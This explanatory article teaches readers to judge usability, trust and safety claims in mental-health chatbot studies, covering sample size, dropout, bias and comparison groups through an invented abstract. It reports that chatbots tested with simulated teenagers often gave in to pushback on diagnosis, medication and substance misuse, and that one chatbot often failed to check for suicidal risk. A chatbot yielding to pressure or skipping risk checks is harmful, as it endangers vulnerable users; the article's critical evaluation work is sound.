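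Users and professionals sometimes agree. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from language models with answers from human therapists. Licensed therapists rated Google Gemini's answers higher on all six qualities, including how clear, encouraging and respectful they were, and ratings from members of the public showed similar trends. Any reader can judge those three qualities from the text, but most lack the knowledge to judge whether advice about stalking software is complete.

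People may follow a chatbot's advice even when they rate it as less safe. In Luettgau's trial, participants' safety ratings did not clearly predict whether they followed the advice, once the researchers had accounted for whether they had said they intended to. The trial couldn't test how people respond to dangerous advice, because a filter blocked the few harmful messages (0.09% of the total) before anyone saw them.

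For ethical reasons, researchers usually test how chatbots handle dangerous situations without involving real users in danger. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from Vals AI and Stanford University, tested chatbots on 983 variants of 106 scenarios with simulated teenagers. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria, and 24.9% when their instructions took account of teenage users. When the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer, most chatbots without those instructions failed to keep within limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. A real teenager might well be more satisfied with a chatbot that gave in.

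Many safety failures are omissions, which are especially hard for users to rate. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians each scored 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. They faulted the chatbot for missing signs of risk altogether in only 1.5% of ratings on that aspect. But in 53.3% of ratings on another aspect, they judged that the chatbot had failed to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and that this failure had a high potential for harm. The chatbot may have sounded concerned, and a user who has never been through a risk assessment wouldn't know which question it had left out.

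## How should a reported result be read?

Users who can't tell which question a chatbot left out may still give it high marks, and researchers may then present those marks as evidence of safety. Consider this invented abstract:

> Eight users rated the chatbot 75 on the System Usability Scale (SD 14) and 5.2 out of 7 for trust, showing that it is safe and ready for clinical use.

Both ratings may accurately reflect what eight people answered. Before drawing conclusions from them, a reader should work out how precise they are and what might have raised or lowered them.

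### Eight users or a hundred?

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average is

mean ± t × SD / √n,

where n is the number of people and t is a multiplier that shrinks as n grows. For eight people t is 2.36, which gives 75 ± 2.36 × 14 / √8, or about 63 to 87. For 100 people with the same mean and standard deviation, t is 1.98 and the interval is about 72 to 78.

The average product scores 68, so ratings from eight users can't establish whether this chatbot is easier to use than average. On Lewis and Sauro's grading curve, its grade could be anywhere from a C− to an A+. The same score from a hundred users would show that it is above average, provided they resembled the people it is meant for. If they were all enthusiasts, the score would be a precise estimate only of how enthusiasts rate it.

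The abstract gives no standard deviation for trust. If it was 1.2, the interval runs from 4.2 to 6.2, or from almost neutral to very trusting.

Even these intervals may understate the uncertainty. *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting* warns that standard methods work poorly for small samples of SUS scores, especially skewed ones. It recommends alternatives such as the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the collected scores.

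Swacha, Radliński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement*, tested how sample size affects the accuracy of an average usability score. They collected SUS ratings of ChatGPT from 231 students, which averaged 75.7, and drew 10,000 random samples at each of several sizes from those ratings. The sample average differed from the full group's by a mean of 5.5 points for samples of five, 4.0 for samples of ten and 1.3 for samples of 100. The researchers recommend at least 100 people for comparing a product with a benchmark.

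Researchers who test only a handful of people often have a rule of thumb in mind. In *Do Statistics Really Require 30 Participants?*, Lewis and Sauro explain that the rule of five users is about finding problems. Eight people are plenty for discovering, for example, that a login page is confusing. Another popular rule, that 12 users are enough, comes from a comparison of two financial websites. Swacha and colleagues point out that those sites scored about 50 and 73, so even a small sample could show which was better.

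Small samples give the weakest evidence about safety. Suppose that none of the eight users came to harm. Even if the chatbot harmed 31% of its users, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm among eight (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so 31% is the upper limit on the harm rate. With 100 unharmed users, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%, which would be 30,000 people if a million used the chatbot.

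### Who answered, and who had left?

"Eight users" could mean eight patients or eight of the developer's friends. Even a well-described sample can differ greatly from the people a clinic treats. Graupensperger and colleagues recruited Spring Health's testers from a panel of people who give feedback on apps. Of the 3,406 who completed the screening, 184 were eligible and 125 took part. One of the most common reasons for exclusion was already being in mental-health care, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about clinical use.

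Self-selection usually raises ratings, since people who dislike chatbots seldom volunteer to test one. In the survey by Swacha and colleagues, students who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it as more usable (a correlation of 0.41). Practice may have made it easier to use, or the students who found it easy may have kept using it. Either way, a study that recruits existing users will probably report a higher score than one that recruits newcomers.

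It is harder to predict how the mix of respondents will skew an open survey. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* acknowledges that its survey may have attracted people with strong opinions. These could include people with a grievance. A careful paper reports where it recruited its participants and how many had used similar products before.

Dropout tends to raise ratings too, because dissatisfied users may leave before the final questionnaire. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 trials and found that about 22% of people given a chatbot dropped out. The figure was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Suppose that ten people began the invented study and that the two who left would have scored the chatbot 40. The average for all ten would then be

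(8 × 75 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 68,

which is exactly average for a product.

Unequal dropout can also distort a comparison between groups. In the longer trials, the odds of leaving were about a third higher with a chatbot than in the comparison group. The difference in shorter trials was smaller and could be due to chance. If the people the chatbot helped least drop out, and researchers average only the remaining people's symptoms, the chatbot will look better than it is. A statistical model that includes everyone randomly assigned to a group can reduce this problem, but it can't recover the missing answers.

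People can also stay in a study but hardly use the product. Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025) describes a review of 79 app trials in which 92% of participants opened the app at least once but only 62% completed the required minimum. Only a quarter of the trials reported the completion rate, and those with poor adherence may have been less likely to report it. The flow diagram is the best place to check for these problems, since it should account for everyone from recruitment to the final questionnaire. If a paper has no diagram, fewer raters than enrolled participants is a warning sign.

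### What did they rate, and what did they know about it?

"Rated the chatbot" might mean that people confided in it for a month, watched someone else use it, or read a few of its replies. A demonstration probably makes a chatbot seem easier to use than it is, because the presenter knows what to type and the viewer never gets stuck. Excerpts make it look better than it is if the researchers chose good ones, and reading only excerpts hides repetition. A description alone may make a tool less appealing. The trainees who saw only slides about a feedback tool were less keen on it than the counsellors who had tried CORE-MI.

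Sometimes raters use the chatbot while pretending to be someone else. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025), trained raters played young people while assessing five chatbots. This is a sensible way to check quality without exposing a distressed teenager to a bad reply, but the raters can't report whether such a teenager would have felt understood. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, reports high concern about how well studies based on written cases represent real people. Words such as "vignette", "persona" and "participants viewed" in the methods section indicate these designs.

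Ratings also depend on who or what raters think is replying. In Ruben and colleagues' study, labelling replies as a chatbot's lowered empathy ratings by about 0.3 points out of 5, so the invented study's trust score could be too high if some users thought a person was writing the replies. Users may also trust a chatbot because they know people supervise it. In Spring Health's study, software flagged worrying messages and a clinician reviewed each one within two hours. Participants who knew this had a good reason to feel safe, but users would not have that reason if the company released the chatbot without the clinicians. A paper should therefore state exactly what participants were told about who or what was replying.

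### Compared with what, and when?

The invented study had no comparison. When researchers compare a new chatbot with an older one, its newness can give it an unfair advantage. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" one.

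The "new" label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. People rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher, although both chatbots worked in the same way. Readers should be wary of comparisons between "our new system" and "the existing system" unless participants saw neutral names such as A and B.

A comparison matters even more for claims about symptoms. Over two weeks, depression and anxiety scores among Spring Health's users each fell by 0.32 standard deviations. But people often join a study when they feel worse than usual, then drift back towards their normal state (regression to the mean). Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think the improvement was larger than waitlist groups usually show. People with the worst symptoms improved most, but this is only weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because regression to the mean would produce the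 same pattern.

A waitlist group helps show how far people return towards normal without a chatbot. However, its members know that they are not getting treatment yet, and people with a chatbot may report improvement because they expect it. The review *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* rated the evidence on its main outcomes as low or very low certainty, mostly because participants knew which treatment they were getting.

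*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* used a better design because it compared a therapy chatbot with both ChatGPT and a control group. If people do equally well with both chatbots, the therapeutic design may add little to ordinary conversation. High dropout weakened the trial, but the comparison with ChatGPT is worth copying.

Results can also depend on when they are measured. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, offered people ten short chatbot sessions over ten days. Immediately afterwards, participants had improved on depression, well-being and several other measures, but by the follow-up these gains no longer differed significantly from the waitlist group's. Without the follow-up, the paper would have reported only the improvement. The abstract gives the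 follow-up as one month, while the methods section gives it as day 21.

Ratings from a first session are likely to be too high for qualities that impress people less over time, such as personalization, which Spring Health's users rated lower after a week. First-session usability ratings could be too low, because people get better with practice. Ratings made from memory may also cover different periods. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* did not specify how far back people should think, so one person might have been rating yesterday's conversation and another a conversation from last year.

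### Were the items altered, and did users answer them separately?

A trust score of "5.2 of 7" could be the average of three items, of all twelve items on the Jian scale after reversing the negative ones, or of its seven positive items alone. If only the positive items were averaged, the same users might also have found the chatbot deceptive. Leaving out items on which a chatbot does badly raises its score, while other changes have less predictable effects. When a scale is described as "adapted from" another, readers should check the appendix for the wording.

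Some changes to a questionnaire are harmless, but someone has to test the altered version to show this. For example, Swacha and colleagues used the all-positive version of the SUS and cite an analysis of 20 products which found that its scores can be compared directly with those from the original.

Even with unaltered items, one good impression may influence users' answers to every question, which is called the halo effect. *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance* reports an experiment with two versions of an app that differed only in appearance. Participants rated the attractive version much more usable (d = 0.86). If the effect were as large in the invented study, where SUS scores had a standard deviation of 14, a more attractive design would raise scores by about 12 points (0.86 × 14).

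Appearance can also affect how people rate content. In *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance*, 331 people rated a website's content and usability differently depending on its appearance, although the researchers had changed neither. Users might likewise rate a chatbot's advice more highly if they like how the chatbot looks.

The usability and trust scores in the invented abstract are therefore not independent evidence in the product's favor. As *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* explains, a halo can strengthen the correlations between ratings, so that a product scores about equally well on everything. However, the five experts who found a diagram assistant easy to use but would not rely on its results were judging usability and trust separately. A halo also isn't always misleading, since someone with an overall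 impression that an app's makers were careless may be right to doubt its advice.

### Who ran the study, and which model did they test?

If the chatbot's developer sat beside the eight users, some of them may just have been polite. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this effect with 450 men in Bangalore, India, in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. In their first experiment, 200 rickshaw drivers and university students watched the same video on two identical phones, and the interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Of the 200, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Among drivers who spoke to a foreign interviewer through a translator, 35 preferred her phone and 7 preferred the other.

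The researchers then made one video visibly worse. Four of 50 drivers preferred the worse one when the interviewer claimed neither video, and 27 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer said the worse one was hers.

Some of this effect may come from novelty rather than politeness, because the interviewer called it "my new player". The effect may also be weaker on an anonymous online form than face to face. Still, a paper should state who collected the ratings and whether that person had built the product. A sentence such as "The first author interviewed participants about the prototype" is a reason to discount the praise, but not the complaints, which participants made despite any wish to please.

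Payment may raise or lower ratings. Participants in Spring Health's study could earn up to $275, and some admitted using the chatbot mainly to reach the threshold for payment. Money may make people rate more generously, but it also keeps bored users in a study who would otherwise have left, and their answers may lower the average.

Many studies of these products come from the companies that make them. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials of social and psychological treatments, asks authors to disclose any involvement by a treatment's developer because such involvement may be associated with the size of the reported effect. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, looked for this association in 28 comparisons from trials of online insomnia treatment. Trials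 with company ties had lower methodological quality, but their results were not significantly better.

I wouldn't take much reassurance from this, because only three of the twelve comparisons with a tie to the developer came from trials with an author affiliated with the company. The other nine involved only sponsorship or funding, so the data barely test what happens when a company evaluates its own product. Company authorship isn't a reason to dismiss a study, but it is a reason to look harder at the comparison group and the dropouts, and to check whether the researchers registered their plans in advance.

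Finally, the abstract doesn't name the model behind the chatbot. Swacha and colleagues list earlier SUS scores for ChatGPT, including two from studies of clinical questions. The GPT-3.5 version scored 64.5 among 194 health workers in Saudi Arabia, and GPT-4 scored 83.4 among 40 people in Germany. The newer model may explain some of the gap, but the raters and their tasks differed too.

A company can also change its product during a study. Spring Health's average of 75.0, for instance, combines ratings of successive versions. The tests ran from September to November 2025, and the paper came out in April 2026, a short delay for a journal but long enough for this software to change. An old result may underrate or overrate the current version, because an update can fix one fault and introduce another. A useful paper names the model and gives the test dates and the developers' instructions to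 the model.

### What the eight users can support

Even without these biases, the invented study's ratings would not show that the chatbot works. In Spring Health's study, people whose first impression was that the replies were personalized improved somewhat more (a correlation of magnitude 0.29). First impressions of trust did not significantly predict improvement, so a high trust score can't replace a measure of symptoms.

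An abstract that mentions no harm does not show that none occurred. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, examined 176 trials and found that fewer than 35% reported adverse events, meaning harmful or unwanted changes during the trial. Reporting has become more common over time. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024), about 6.7% of people got worse in the 13 app groups with usable data. Some of them would have got worse anyway, so researchers need a comparison group to estimate how many the app harmed.

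Assuming that the eight people used the chatbot themselves, a conclusion that fits the data would be:

> Eight users gave the chatbot an average SUS score of 75 (95% interval 63 to 87) and an average trust rating of 5.2 out of 7. They generally found it usable, but the sample was too small to show whether it is easier to use than an average product. We did not measure reliance, symptoms or safety, so these results do not support clinical use. They justify a larger usability study and separate safety tests.

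Each stronger claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Easy to use | SUS scores with an interval, from enough intended users who tried the system themselves, and a record of whether they could complete typical tasks |
| Trusted | Answers to a tested trust questionnaire from people who know what they are using, with distrust reported separately |
| Relied on appropriately | Records of how often people accept sound advice and reject unsound advice, with experts judging which is which |
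| Effective | Symptoms or daily functioning in a randomised trial with a fair comparison, later follow-up and an account of dropouts |
| Safe | Expert-scored tests of the current version with crisis messages, then active monitoring for harm in a large group that includes people at risk, against a comparison group |
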